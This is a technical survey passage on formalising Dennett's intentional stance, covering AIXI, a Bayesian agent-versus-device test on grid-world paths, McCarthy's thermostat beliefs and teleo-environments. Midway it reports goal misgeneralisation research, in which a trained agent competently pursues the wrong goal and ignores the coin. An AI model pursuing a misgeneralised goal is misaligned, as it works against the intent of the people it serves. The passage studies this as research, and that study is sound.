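AIXI does not know its environment, so it considers every computable one. It initially assigns higher probabilities to simpler environments with simpler reward functions, as *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains. At each step, it updates these probabilities and takes the action with the highest expected reward. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* derives AIXI from an agent that knows the true environment by replacing that environment with a version of Solomonoff's prior.

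AIXI normally receives its reward as part of its input, and the problem is to determine what it will do. The inverse problem is to determine, from a record of actions, which utility function would have led AIXI to take them. Nobody can carry this out, because it requires knowing what AIXI would do under every candidate utility function, and AIXI is not computable.

Another problem would remain even with unlimited computing power. For devices, a poor choice of programming language adds a fixed number of bits to the description, which matters less as the history grows. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that AIXI has no comparable guarantee. For any computable policy, they construct a "dogmatic" prior that gives most of its weight to an environment that behaves normally as long as AIXI follows the policy, but never gives any reward again after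 a single deviation.

AIXI then has little reason to deviate. On a scale where the best possible future is worth 1, Leike and Hutter can build the prior so that any deviation is worth less than 0.01. AIXI therefore follows the policy as long as it expects a value above 0.01 from doing so. Because it never deviates, it never learns that the threat was empty. If AIXI maximizes reward over only a finite number of steps, every policy is uniquely optimal under some prior of this kind.

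An observer who wants to invert AIXI must therefore assume a prior as well as a goal. A system that always turns left might like turning left, or it might want something else and believe that turning right is fatal. If she assumes the wrong prior, further observation might not reveal the mistake.

### What becomes of beliefs

In Dennett's intentional stance, the observer attributes beliefs as well as desires to a system. In the formal version, the environment that the observer uses to calculate values takes the place of the agent's beliefs. Orseau and colleagues allow the agent either to know its environment or to have a mixture of possible environments, which it updates by Bayes' rule.

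The mixture is closer to Dennett's rule of attributing to a system the relevant truths that its experience has made available. Suppose a balloon is at the end of one of two corridors and the triangle has not seen which. It may be sensible for the triangle to look in the nearer corridor first and turn back if the balloon isn't there. In that case, an observer who assumes that the triangle knows where the balloon is would count every step into the corridor as a mistake and only the steps back out as best actions.

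The experiments make that assumption. The observer calculates the best actions from a complete map of the maze that includes the balloons, while the device's table uses only the last move and the single cell ahead. On some runs, part of the agent description's success may therefore come from the map rather than the goal. A table that listed a move for every position in the maze could also lead the triangle to a balloon.

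An agent assumed to know its environment also cannot have false beliefs about it. If somebody moves the balloon from the right-hand arm to another arm before the ten steps along the corridor, and the triangle doesn't notice, it still goes right. Every step is now a mistake under all four goals, so the probability of the run falls from 1/44 to $3^{-10}/11$, or about 1 in 650,000. The negative log likelihood rises from 5.5 bits to 19.3, almost as high as the 20 bits for random guessing. Someone using Dennett's strategy would say that the triangle thinks the balloon is still in the right-hand arm, and would predict its moves as easily as before.

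Orseau and colleagues' general definition allows this belief, because $\mu$ may be a wrong model of the world, but the observer would have to supply the wrong model herself. The mixture sums the results for different utility functions, all with the same $\mu$, so she cannot use it to infer the agent's beliefs from its behaviour. She can attribute an unexpected action to a mistake, a different goal or, with the switching prior, a change of goal, but not to something the agent did not know.

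Fixing the environment in advance is normal in this field. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also holds the environment's probabilities constant while it infers the reward, and leaves the alternative to an appendix. Other methods infer goals and beliefs together. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) does this for an agent that sees only part of its surroundings and acts on a probability distribution over the rest. McGregor and colleagues combine an agent's beliefs and goals in a single object, a teleo-environment.

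Inferring an agent's beliefs as well as its goal multiplies the number of hypotheses to consider. *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2024) keeps this number manageable by dividing each agent's confidence into a few equal portions and considering every way of distributing them over the possible states of the world. With three portions and three states, there are ten possible beliefs, so four goals would give 40 combinations of a goal and an initial belief, compared with four hypotheses for the goal alone.

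More combinations also mean more ways to explain the same behaviour. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that an internal model of the world guides the agent, and ask how well an observer who has seen only its behaviour can predict what it will do in a new environment. They derive bounds on its future behaviour that no better interpretation of the same data could narrow.

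## Weighing the two descriptions with Bayes' rule

The device mixture $M_d$ and the agent mixture $M_g$ each give a probability to the same record of outputs, so the observer can treat them as two competing hypotheses. Orseau and colleagues give each a prior of 1/2. The two halves cancel in Bayes' rule, which leaves

$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{history})=\frac{M_g}{M_g+M_d}.$$

Here $M_g$ and $M_d$ are the probabilities that the two mixtures assign to the outputs so far. The probability of "device" is 1 minus this fraction. The formula assumes that every history comes from one mixture or the other, so a system that both mixtures describe badly still gets one of the two labels.

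With equal priors, the odds of agent to device are $M_g/M_d$, so they depend only on the difference between the two negative log likelihoods. Each bit of difference doubles the odds, and each nat (the unit for natural logarithms) multiplies them by about 2.72. Ten steps along the corridor have a negative log likelihood of 5.5 bits under the agent mixture and 8.2 under the device mixture. The difference of 2.7 bits makes the odds 6.5 to 1, so the triangle is an agent with probability 87%.

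The observer can also calculate the probability that the triangle is an agent with a particular goal. After three steps along the corridor, the probability that the triangle is an agent is 58%. If it is an agent, the probability that it wants the balloon on the right is 90%. Multiplying the two gives a 52% probability that the triangle is an agent that wants that balloon.

### Evidence from the corridor and the loop

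For $T$ steps to the right along the corridor, the two closed forms give

$$\frac{M_g}{M_d}=\frac{(T+2)(T+3)}{24}\,\bigl(1+3^{\,1-T}\bigr).$$

The probability of "agent" is 0.50 after one step, 0.53 after two, 0.58 after three and 0.87 after ten. The first step is no evidence either way, because the observer gives every first move a probability of 1/4 whether the triangle is an agent or a device. For an agent, she does so because a balloon lies in each of the four directions and she thinks each is equally likely to be the goal. If the triangle is an agent, she can tell from the step which balloon it wants.

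After that, both descriptions predict more steps to the right, but the agent description gives them a slightly higher probability. After ten steps, it gives another step to the right a probability of 11/12, while the device description gives it 11/14. The eleventh step therefore multiplies the odds by only 14/12, or about 1.17, and later steps multiply them by even less.

This small advantage comes from how the formulas count moves, not from planning. The device formula adds one to the count of each of the four moves, whereas the agent formula adds one to the count of best actions and one to the count of mistakes. With two categories instead of four, the agent formula assigns high probability to the observed moves sooner. A run down a straight corridor is weak evidence of a goal because "keep going" also describes it well.

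A bend in the corridor is much better evidence for the agent description. Suppose that after the ten steps the corridor turns upwards and the triangle turns with it. "Wall ahead, last move right" is a new context for the device table, so the move up has a probability of 1/4. The next move up is also in a new context and has the same probability. The agent description gives these two moves probabilities of 11/12 and 12/13, because it assumes that a triangle that has moved efficiently will probably keep doing so. Together the two moves multiply the odds by 13.5, from 6.5 to 1 to 88 to 1, which is more than the previous ten steps did. If a later bend leads down instead of up, the device's counts for that context will favour the wrong move, while the agent description will still predict the turn.

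In the other example, the triangle goes round a small loop in an open space. The probability of "device" is 0.65 after one loop, 0.94 after two and 0.997 after three. The first loop provides little evidence because the device mixture has no earlier data on any of the loop's four contexts. By the third loop, it assigns each move a probability of 1/2. The agent mixture's probability for each move stays at about 1/4, because half the triangle's moves are mistakes whichever balloon it wants.

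The evidence therefore grows much faster in the loop than in the corridor. In the corridor, both descriptions get better at predicting the triangle, and the odds grow roughly with the square of the number of steps. In the loop, only the "device" description gets better. The second lap multiplies the odds in its favour by 8.6 and the third by 19, and the factor keeps rising towards 4<sup>4</sup>, or 256.

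### Six paths through the grid world

Orseau and colleagues tried the test on six paths. The table gives the negative log likelihoods in nats and the odds they imply under equal priors. The path with a change of goal has two rows, one for an agent description that includes the switching prior, which allows for such changes, and one for a description without it.

| Path | Device | Agent | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
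| Circling for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | 290 million to 1 for device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 940 to 1 for agent |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, where 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | 98,000 to 1 for agent |
| Following walls | 26.09 | 43.33 | 31 million to 1 for device |
| Changing goals, with the switching prior | 64.49 | 30.30 | 700 trillion to 1 for agent |
| Changing goals, without it | 64.49 | 92.14 | 1 trillion to 1 for device |
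| Random moves for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | 12 to 1 for device |

The published posteriors agree with these likelihoods except for one small error. For the circling path, Orseau and colleagues report 19.40 as the negative logarithm of the agent's posterior, but their likelihoods give 19.47.

The circling path and the direct path to the magenta balloon have almost the same device score, but their agent scores differ. The circling path's agent score is 37.48, worse than the 34.66 that random guessing would score over 25 moves. Orseau and colleagues point out that even the direct path has a fairly simple device description, so its odds in favor of an agent are the lowest of any path that the test classified as an agent's.

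The odds for the slow journey to the blue balloon are about a hundred times higher than for the direct one to the magenta balloon, even though the triangle made between 15 and 30 mistakes on the way. Each mistake wasted one or two steps, for a total of 30 extra steps. Orseau and colleagues explain that the balloon is hard to reach, which makes up for the poor route. The device description is not much better than guessing here, at 1.27 nats per step compared with 1.39, while the agent description gets 1.09. This small advantage per step adds up over 66 steps. The posterior measures how sure the observer should be that "agent" is the better label, so it can be higher for a clumsy agent that she watches for a long time than for a perfect one that she sees briefly.

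On the wall-following path, the triangle seems to want to avoid walls. Orseau and colleagues think this impression fades once someone states the rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right". But avoiding walls was not one of the four goals in their agent mixture, so they showed only that the rule was more probable than the hypothesis that the triangle wanted a balloon. The rule would likely have been more probable than a wall-avoiding goal too, because several moves usually avoid a wall equally well, and the goal does little to predict which one the triangle will make.

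For the path with a change of goal, the observer reaches opposite verdicts from the same moves, both with enormous odds, depending on whether she allows agents to switch goals. Odds of a trillion to one therefore compare only the hypotheses on her list and don't show whether the list is any good. The comparison is also slightly uneven, because Orseau and colleagues let an agent switch between goals but did not let a device switch between tables of responses.

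### A random walk is not much of a device

The random path counts as a device, with a posterior of 0.92 against 0.08 for an agent. But both descriptions do worse than random guessing, which would score 138.6 nats over 100 moves (lower is better), compared with 141.64 for the device and 144.11 for the agent.

Much of the device's narrow lead over the agent comes from luck. Orseau and colleagues list how often the triangle made each move in each context, and the device formula applied to those counts gives exactly 141.64 nats. The counts cover 99 moves, for which guessing would score 137.2. In the context with a wall ahead and a last move up, the triangle moved right all four times. Those moves added 3.56 nats to the device mixture's score, whereas guessing would have added 5.55. If they had added 5.55, the device's lead would have been about 0.5 nats instead of 2.47, and its posterior would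 have been 62%.

With only two hypotheses, "device" covers both systems that follow a simple rule and systems in which the observer can find no rule. An observer could separate these by adding a third hypothesis, that the system picks each move at random. If all three hypotheses have a prior of 1/3, the random path gets a posterior of 95% for "random", 5% for "device" and less than 1% for "agent". The observer would still attribute the circling path to a device and the path to the blue balloon to an agent.

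### Paths with a known source

The formulas distinguished paths that most people would classify differently, although they attributed the path with a change of goal to an agent only with the switching prior. The six paths can't show that these classifications are correct, because the experimenter chose the triangle's moves, and a person who steers a triangle in circles has the goal of making it go in circles. The test compares descriptions of a path without using information about what produced it. The agent descriptions also had the advantage of a complete map of the maze and only four possible goals.

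A later experiment removed some of these limitations. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) studied systems that stay competent in a new environment but pursue the wrong goal. They trained one system in a video game where the coin it had to reach was always at the right end of the level. When they put the coin elsewhere, the system usually ignored it and ran to the right end.

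They used the comparison between agents and devices to distinguish this failure from plain incompetence. On their definition, a system's goal has misgeneralised if the system earns little reward in the new environment and the agent mixture gives its paths a higher probability, on average, than the device mixture does. With equal priors, the second condition is the same as a posterior above 1/2 for "agent".

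Orseau joined the project and ran the test on a grid of 20 by 20 squares, with every accessible square as a possible goal. Here programs generated the paths, so their source was known. Some paths took the shortest route to a fixed goal, and others to where the goal used to be or to a goal that moved from run to run. All of these scored between 5.7 and 14.1 nats as agents and between 20.8 and 30.5 as devices, so the test still recognised efficient movement with the larger list of goals and classified the paths as agents with near certainty.

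The remaining paths imitated a system that had memorised a single route. From an unfamiliar starting point, it moved at random for up to 50 steps. If it crossed the route, it followed it to the goal. These paths scored 72 as agents and 69 as devices, giving "agent" a posterior of 6.7%. Guessing 50 moves at random would score 69.3, so "device" again seems to have been favoured even though it predicted the moves little better than chance.

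The programs that generated the efficient paths always took a shortest route, as the agent model predicts. Langosco and colleagues did not apply the test to the video-game systems they had trained. They say that a useful prior over goals is generally hard to define and that the calculation soon becomes intractable in large, complex environments. They also find the division into agents and devices restrictive, because a system of several agents does not fit naturally into either class.

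*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* trains a classifier to tell two kinds of policy apart instead of calculating the mixtures. It generates half the policies by choosing a random reward function and finding the best policy for it, and the other half by choosing actions at random. The probability the classifier gives to the first kind estimates the posterior. In small artificial worlds with ten states and four actions, the most useful clue was whether a policy stayed in the same state, which random policies did more often. But this version compares agents only with arbitrary tables of actions, so it too leaves out devices with simple rules.

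### A verdict relative to the observer

Orseau and colleagues call their posterior subjective. They hold that whether a system is an agent depends on what the observer already knows and on how efficiently she can apply each kind of description.

The prior of 1/2 is the easiest part to change. An observer who thinks that only one moving triangle in a thousand is an agent would multiply the odds for the direct path to the magenta balloon, 940 to 1, by prior odds of 1 to 999. Her posterior for "agent" would be 49% instead of 99.9%. Her conclusion about the path with a change of goal would hardly change, because odds of 700 trillion to 1 far outweigh any ordinary prior.

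More observation eventually corrects a prior like hers, though how quickly depends on the behaviour. In the straight corridor, she would need 153 steps before "agent" became more likely than "device". In the open space, an observer with an equally strong prejudice against devices would change her mind by the end of the fourth loop, after 16 steps. No amount of observation helps if the right hypothesis is missing from the observer's list, as when someone without the switching prior watches a triangle change its goal.

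Her computing power matters because she can use a goal to predict moves only if she can work out which moves serve it. A beginner and a strong player who watch the same games of go can therefore reach different posteriors without either misapplying Bayes' rule. For Dennett, though, the beginner has missed a real pattern.

Unlimited computing power would also limit how far the agent description can lead. If the observer's devices include every computer program, some of them are planners. A program that takes a goal and works out the best actions becomes a device once someone writes a particular goal into it. The planning part, which Orseau and colleagues call an interpreter, is the same for every goal, so describing an agent as a device adds at most a fixed number of bits. If the interpreter takes 200 bits, the agent description can never lead by more than about 200 bits, however long the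 history. The response tables in the grid world cannot plan, so the lead there has no such limit.

A real observer also cares how long a calculation takes, and the intentional stance was attractive mainly because it saves calculation. The speed prior takes this into account by giving less weight to devices that run slowly. Orseau and colleagues see a problem with using it here, because it penalizes a device for the time it spends planning but doesn't penalize the agent description for the same planning. The observer works out the agent's best actions, and that time isn't counted. If any device can also be described as an agent, everything may then look like an agent.

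As a remedy, they suggest penalizing the agents by giving a goal of $\ell$ bits a weight of $2^{-2\ell}$ instead of $2^{-\ell}$. For a goal of 20 bits, this lowers the weight from about one in a million to about one in a trillion. They offer this penalty only as an example and do not argue that it is the right size. A penalty based on length also seems poorly suited to the problem, since "win at go" is a very short goal that takes a huge amount of planning. Penalizing both descriptions for the time they take would be fairer, but the result would then depend explicitly on how much the observer values their time.

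A more recent paper, *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argues that we can measure a system's agency only relative to a reference frame.

### An earlier version in cellular automata

*Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models* (Oesterheld, 2015) combined Bayes' rule with the intentional stance three years before Orseau and colleagues did. Oesterheld wanted to formalize preference utilitarianism, the ethical view that we should satisfy everyone's preferences as far as possible. This requires knowing who has preferences and what those preferences are, in a world that contains only physics. He modeled such a world with cellular automata, which include the Game of Life.

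For Oesterheld, any pattern on a finite set of cells is a "structure", and a utility function $u$ gives a score to the whole history of the world. The probability that a structure $s$, present at time step $i$, has the utility function $u$ is

$$P(u\mid s@i)=\frac{P(s@i\mid u)\,P(u)}{P(s@i)}.$$

Nobody chose the structure, so Oesterheld interprets the likelihood $P(s@i\mid u)$ as the probability that an approximately rational being who wanted to maximise $u$ would pick $s$ to put in that place at that time. He identifies the being's approximate rationality with the assumption of rationality in Dennett's intentional stance, and describes his method as "reversing Dennett's intentional stance with Bayes' theorem". For the prior $P(u)$ he suggests Solomonoff's weights, which favour simple goals.

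The likelihoods of all the structures that could occupy the same cells add up to 1. If almost any structure would promote a goal, the fact that a particular structure promotes it is therefore only weak evidence that it has that goal. Oesterheld's example is entropy, which increases nearly everywhere, so we do not normally say that an object wants to increase it.

This scheme has no separate category for devices, so a structure without goals should instead get a high probability for a constant utility function, which gives every history the same score. A three-by-three block of cells, such as the one a glider occupies, has 2<sup>9</sup>, or 512, possible patterns, and a being who did not care would presumably pick each with a probability of 1/512. Even if the glider were the only pattern that served some goal, its likelihood under that goal would be at most 512 times as high as under indifference.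 A factor of 512 offsets nine bits of description length, so any goal that takes more than nine bits longer to state than "don't care" will have a lower posterior.

A constant utility function is thus a baseline that goals must outperform, as random guessing would be if it were added to the grid world as a third hypothesis. But the constant function does not explain a structure that is orderly without serving any purpose, such as a long row of identical blocks. Orseau and colleagues' device mixture does explain behaviour that is orderly in this way.

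Unlike them, Oesterheld does not need anyone to mark off the system in advance. He considers every structure on every finite set of cells at every time step, weights each possible utility function by its posterior, and adds up the results to get the total welfare of the world. But nobody can compute this total, even for a simulated automaton. He calls the priors "ultimately subjective" and points out that the likelihood cannot be made exact until philosophers agree on what it is rational to choose. He also worries that huge numbers of trivial structures with trivial preferences might dominate the total, which is hard to check without being able to compute it.

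## Attributing beliefs as well as goals

Orseau and colleagues ask which of two descriptions predicts a system better. Another way to formalise the intentional stance is to ask whether everything the system does would be rational given some set of beliefs and some goal. If so, an observer may attribute those beliefs and that goal to the system, even if a mechanical description predicts just as well. This approach deals with beliefs much more fully than the grid-world experiments, where the observer assumed that the triangle knew the whole maze.

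### McCarthy's thermostat

The computer scientist John McCarthy argued in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) that people can legitimately ascribe beliefs to machines as simple as thermostats. In his view, an ascription is legitimate if it expresses the same information about a machine as it would about a person, and useful if it helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine.

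McCarthy's example is a thermostat that turns the heating on when the room is a degree below the set temperature, turns it off when the room is a degree above, and otherwise leaves it as it is. He ascribes three possible beliefs to the thermostat (the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He ascribes no other beliefs to it, not even one about whether the heating is on. He admits that nobody needs these beliefs to understand a thermostat. But thermostats measure temperature in many different ways, and the same three beliefs apply to all of them.

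Attributing beliefs can also help diagnose faults. When the upstairs of McCarthy's house became too hot, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that the rooms were cold, or the furnace's thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was cold. Neither was mistaken, and the cause was a stuck valve. Dennett explains malfunctions only from the physical stance, but here asking about beliefs helped narrow down which part to inspect.

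McCarthy thought attributing beliefs to a program could be useful even to someone who has its complete code. The program's current state may be impossible to observe, and a simulation may run a billion times too slowly. Attributing beliefs can also support general statements about the program that no finite number of simulations could establish.

His formal proposal uses a function $B(s,p)$, which is true if the machine believes the sentence $p$ when in state $s$. He doubted that any single formula could pick out the right $B$ for every machine, so he listed criteria for judging a whole set of ascriptions. A machine's beliefs should include the obvious consequences of its other beliefs, be as consistent as possible and change in a reasonable way as new information arrives. The machine should do what it believes will achieve its goals. Other things being equal, fewer beliefs are better, so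 we ascribe none to a stone.

McCarthy compared ascribing beliefs to breaking a cipher. Codebreakers never prove that their solution is the only one, but they almost never find two different solutions unless the message is very short. Similarly, he expected that two radically different ascriptions of belief would probably not be equally good for any system of practical interest, but later formal work does not support this.

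### Internal states as beliefs

McCarthy's requirement that beliefs change in a reasonable way has an exact counterpart in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021), which requires beliefs to change by Bayes' rule. The paper considers a machine whose internal state changes each time it receives an input. An interpretation map assigns each internal state a probability distribution over a hidden variable, which the machine cannot observe directly. The observer also supplies a model of how the hidden variable changes and which inputs it produces.

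The interpretation is consistent if the machine's changes of state always match Bayes' rule. Suppose that the hidden variable $h$ is fixed and that an input $x$ moves the machine from state $m$ to state $m'$. If $\psi_m(h)$ is the probability that the interpretation map assigns to $h$ in state $m$, then consistency requires

$$\psi_{m'}(h)=\frac{P(x\mid h)\,\psi_m(h)}{\sum_{k}P(x\mid k)\,\psi_m(k)}.$$

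If the model gives the input a probability of zero, Bayes' rule does not specify a posterior, and the definition allows any belief afterwards.

One of Virgo and colleagues' examples is a counter that adds 1 for each head it receives and subtracts 1 for each tail, so it stores only the difference between the two totals. They interpret it as working out which of two coins is producing its inputs. Suppose that coin A lands heads two thirds of the time and coin B one third. If the odds are even at the start, each head doubles the odds in favour of A and each tail halves them. A count of $d$ therefore represents odds of $2^d$ to 1 in favour of A. A count of 3, for example, represents odds of 8 to 1, or a belief of 89% in coin A. Another head moves the count to 4, which represents odds of 16 to 1, as Bayes' rule requires.

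A consistent belief can still be false. If heads and tails alternate, the counter moves back and forth between 0 and 1 forever. Under this interpretation, it always believes that it is watching independent tosses of one of the two coins, even though the tosses follow a pattern. Whether an interpretation is consistent depends only on how the machine changes state, not on where its inputs come from.

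### Adding a goal

Biehl and Virgo extend this method to agents by using a standard type of decision problem, the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). A POMDP has a hidden state, which the agent's actions may change. The agent's inputs give it only partial information about this state, and the reward at each step depends on the state and the agent's action. A machine counts as solving a POMDP if its internal states have a consistent interpretation as beliefs about the hidden state, and if its output in each internal state is the action that maximises expected discounted reward given those beliefs. The machine never observes the reward, and neither the reward nor the hidden state has to exist outside the interpretation.

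The coin counter can become an agent in this sense if it also has an output. Suppose it displays "A" when it is at 3 or above and "B" otherwise. With the beliefs described above, the odds in favour of coin A are 4 to 1 at 2 and 8 to 1 at 3. The counter's display is optimal for an agent that loses six times as much by wrongly displaying "A" as by wrongly displaying "B". At 2, the expected loss is 6 × 1/5 = 1.2 for "A" and 4/5 = 0.8 for "B". At 3, it is 6 × 1/9 = 0.67 for "A" and 8/9 = 0.89 for "B".

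But the display is also optimal for an agent that minds both mistakes equally and initially thinks coin B is six times as likely as coin A. This agent's odds of A to B are 4 to 6 at 2 and 8 to 6 at 3. The observer could also suppose that the coins land heads three quarters and one quarter of the time, and adjust the losses to match.

No experiment on the counter could decide between these interpretations, because under all of them it displays the same thing after every series of inputs. Virgo and colleagues leave open whether wider facts could settle the choice, such as what the designer intended or what evolution selected for. Dennett also based his ascriptions partly on a creature's needs and on the assumption that it is well designed.

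In Biehl and Virgo's own example, adapted from a problem Sondik published in 1978, the outputs affect the hidden state. The machine's internal state is a number between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the probability that the hidden state is 1 rather than 2. When its internal state is 0.5, the machine outputs 2, and the model then gives a probability of 0.45 that the next hidden state is 1. Input 1 has a probability of 0.9 if the next hidden state is 1 and 0.4 if it is 2. After input 1, Bayes' rule therefore gives a probability of 0.405/(0.405 + 0.22) = 0.648 that the hidden state is 1, and the machine's internal state changes to exactly that number.

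The machine's outputs are harder to justify than its belief updates. When it is certain that the hidden state is 1, it outputs 2. With the rewards Biehl and Virgo list, this earns nothing, while output 1 would earn 4 immediately, and the later effects seem too small to make up the difference. The listed rewards may contain a mistake, but that would not affect the belief updates, which are correct.

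Consistency is a strict test for machines with any randomness. Bayes' rule gives only one posterior for each prior and input, so if an input might take the machine from one state to either of two others, those two must stand for the same belief. Virgo and colleagues show that if every input could take a finite machine from any state to any other, however improbably, then all its states must stand for the same belief, so it never learns anything. A coin counter with a limited range and a one-in-a-billion chance of jumping to a random number would therefore have only trivial interpretations, although it would almost always behave like a perfect one. Orseau and colleagues' comparison would give nearly the same result for both counters, because it measures how well a description predicts. Virgo and colleagues expect that similar equations exist for approximate reasoning, which would make the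 test less sensitive to such rare events.

### Teleo-environments

McGregor and colleagues interpret a system's behaviour without considering its internal states. They describe the behaviour with a transducer, the same kind of function as Orseau and colleagues' devices. After each output and input, the transducer turns into another one, which describes how the system will behave from then on. For example, a thermostat has a different transducer after a cold reading than after a warm one.

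For the intentional description, they use a teleo-environment. This is also a transducer, but it takes the system's actions as inputs and returns sensor readings. At each step it also either gives a success signal or does not, and the agent cannot see this signal. The agent's goal is to make success happen at least once. If $\pi$ is the agent's policy and $\varepsilon$ the teleo-environment, the quantity to maximise is

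$$S(\pi,\varepsilon)=\sum_{n} P(\text{success happens for the first time at step } n).$$

This differs from the usual discounted reward because a second success adds nothing and a late success is worth as much as an early one. The agent has a reason to hurry only if waiting could make success less likely.

An observer may attribute a teleo-environment to a system if no other policy has a higher chance of success in it than the system's own. She then attributes both a goal and a belief about how the world works. The belief can be false. If somebody moves a balloon and the triangle heads for its old location, an observer can attribute to the triangle a teleo-environment in which the balloon is still there, so she no longer has to count the triangle's steps as mistakes.

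In McGregor and colleagues' method, the environment varies along with the goal, so they think a practical version would probably need too much computation. They study only the method's mathematical properties.

### Acting as if success has not happened yet

After each step, the agent's policy becomes a policy for the remaining steps, and an observer who has attributed beliefs to the agent will want to update those beliefs. In an example from McGregor and colleagues, the agent succeeds on the first step with probability 0.9 and enters environment X. Otherwise it enters environment Y. On the second step, action A brings success in X and action B brings success in Y, but the agent cannot sense which environment it is in.

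The agent should always choose B, as if it were certain to be in Y, even though ordinary Bayesian updating makes it 90% confident that it is in X, which would normally favour A. If it is in X, it has already succeeded, and a second success adds nothing. Choosing A therefore leaves its overall chance of success at 0.9, while choosing B raises it to 0.9 + 0.1 = 1. For the same reason, a lost climber who may already have got a distress call through should make the next call as if nobody had heard the first.

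McGregor and colleagues call the corresponding way of updating beliefs value-laden filtering, where "filtering" is the usual name for keeping beliefs up to date about something that changes over time. The observer updates the teleo-environment on the agent's action, its sensor reading and the assumption that success did not happen at that step. She assumes this even though the agent cannot see the success signal and success may in fact have happened.

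McGregor and colleagues prove that this always works for agents without limits on memory or computation. If a policy is optimal for a teleo-environment, then after any possible sequence of actions and readings, the rest of the policy is optimal for the updated teleo-environment. Otherwise, the agent could raise its overall chance of success by following the original policy up to that point and then switching to a better one, so the original policy could not have been optimal. The argument is a version of Bellman's principle in dynamic programming, that the remainder of an optimal plan is optimal for the remaining problem.

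The updated belief in this example is strange. An outside observer predicting the agent's next sensor reading would still think X was nine times as likely as Y. It seems more natural to say that the agent thinks it is probably in X but that its choice matters only if it is in Y.

The observer can say this by using a construction called single-success truncation, which changes a teleo-environment so that no more success signals follow the first one, while the sensor readings stay the same. Because only the first success counted anyway, every policy has the same chance of success as before, and the same policies are optimal. In the example, the agent can now update in the ordinary way and be 90% confident that it is in X. Success is no longer possible in X, so the agent chooses B, which has a 0.1 chance of success on this step, over A, which has none.

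McGregor and colleagues prove that ordinary updating works after truncation whenever value-laden filtering worked before it. The agent behaves the same way under both interpretations, so an observer cannot tell from its behaviour whether the agent is certain that it is in Y or thinks this unlikely.

### The absent-minded driver

Real agents have limited memory and computing power, so the best policy they can follow may not be the best possible. McGregor and colleagues represent such a limit as the set of policies the agent can follow, and look for the best policy in that set. They show that updating can then fail, using a version of Piccione and Rubinstein's (1997) absent-minded driver problem.

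A motorway has infinitely many identical exits, and a driver wants to leave at the second. He has no memory, so he can't tell how many exits he has passed and must treat them all alike. If he continues past each exit with probability $p$, he passes the first and takes the second with probability $p(1-p)$, which is highest at $p=1/2$, where it equals 1/4. His best policy is therefore to toss a coin at every exit. If he always turned off, he would leave at the first exit, and if he never did, he would miss the second. Agents without such limits never need to randomise, because every teleo-environment has a deterministic optimal policy.

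Suppose the driver has passed the first exit. In the updated teleo-environment, he succeeds by turning off at the next exit. A driver without memory who turned off 99% of the time would have a 99% chance of success there, but this driver still tosses a coin and has only a 50% chance. His policy was the best available for the original beliefs but is not for the updated ones. So an observer can attribute to him at the start the belief that he needs the second exit, but once he has passed the first, she cannot attribute to him the belief that he needs the next one. This is reasonable, since he does not know he has passed an exit.

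The proof fails here because it requires that the agent can switch to a better policy after a particular history, and the driver cannot. McGregor and colleagues describe another problem, for agents with a fixed number of memory states, in which the beliefs fail to update even though the best available policy involves no randomness, so randomness is not the cause. Value-laden filtering still works under some other limits. If an agent's hand slips at least 1% of the time at every step, for example, it can still switch to a better policy with the same slips.

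### Free energy and representation theorems

The free energy principle, a body of theory that the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed, also treats a system's internal states as beliefs about the outside world. Its supporters generally look for one privileged set of beliefs for each system and derive its model of the world from its actual or typical surroundings. McGregor and colleagues consider every set of beliefs that fits, including beliefs about a world very different from the real one. The free energy principle makes it harder to describe an agent that reasons well from a false model, such as the coin counter that receives alternating heads and tails.

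The free energy principle has the advantage of covering approximate reasoning, while Biehl and Virgo require exact Bayesian updating. But the principle assumes that the combined statistics of a system and its surroundings no longer change, an assumption Virgo and colleagues don't need. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025) connects interpretation maps with the principle from control theory that a successful controller must contain a model of what it has to control or counteract.

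*A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) emphasises that the observer, not the system, chooses the interpretation map. Dennett also held that people are free to choose whether to take the intentional stance, but for him the objective question was how well the stance predicts, whereas in the consistency approach it is whether a particular interpretation fits.

Representation theorems, an older group of results in decision theory, also derive beliefs or values from something simpler, in this case an agent's preferences. They show that if the preferences satisfy certain conditions, the agent ranks its options as if by expected utility. The preferences are between lotteries in von Neumann and Morgenstern's version and between acts in Savage's. The resulting utilities are unique except for simple changes, such as a different scale.

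McGregor and colleagues work only from behaviour. They point out that we cannot infer an agent's preferences from its choices without knowing its beliefs, or infer its beliefs without knowing something about what it values. Their interpretations are therefore much less unique than those of decision theory. Completely different kinds of teleo-environment can fit a single policy, contrary to what McCarthy expected from his comparison with ciphers.

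### When is the intentional description more useful?

McGregor and colleagues note that the beliefs they attribute to agents have content but no particular form. Someone may believe that a jar holds seven biscuits without believing that the number of biscuits squared is 49, even though both beliefs would describe the same state of the jar. A teleo-environment cannot represent this difference, which matters for predicting an agent's delays and mistakes.

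McGregor and colleagues consider a different gap crucial. Dennett held that the intentional stance is much more productive for some systems than for others, and for some of them more productive than the physical stance. Their framework determines only which beliefs and goals an observer can consistently attribute to a system. It cannot rank these attributions by how natural or useful they are, or compare any of them with a mechanical description. For any system whose behaviour involves no chance, it allows even the attribution "it believes that it will fail unless it does exactly what it does", though they doubt that this would ever be a fruitful explanation of a real agent.

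They suspect the answer lies in the limits on real agents' reasoning, which they have only begun to study. The test for consistency has no equivalent of McCarthy's preference for fewer beliefs or Orseau and colleagues' higher weights for simpler goals, each of which supplies part of what is missing.

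## Why any behaviour can be given either description

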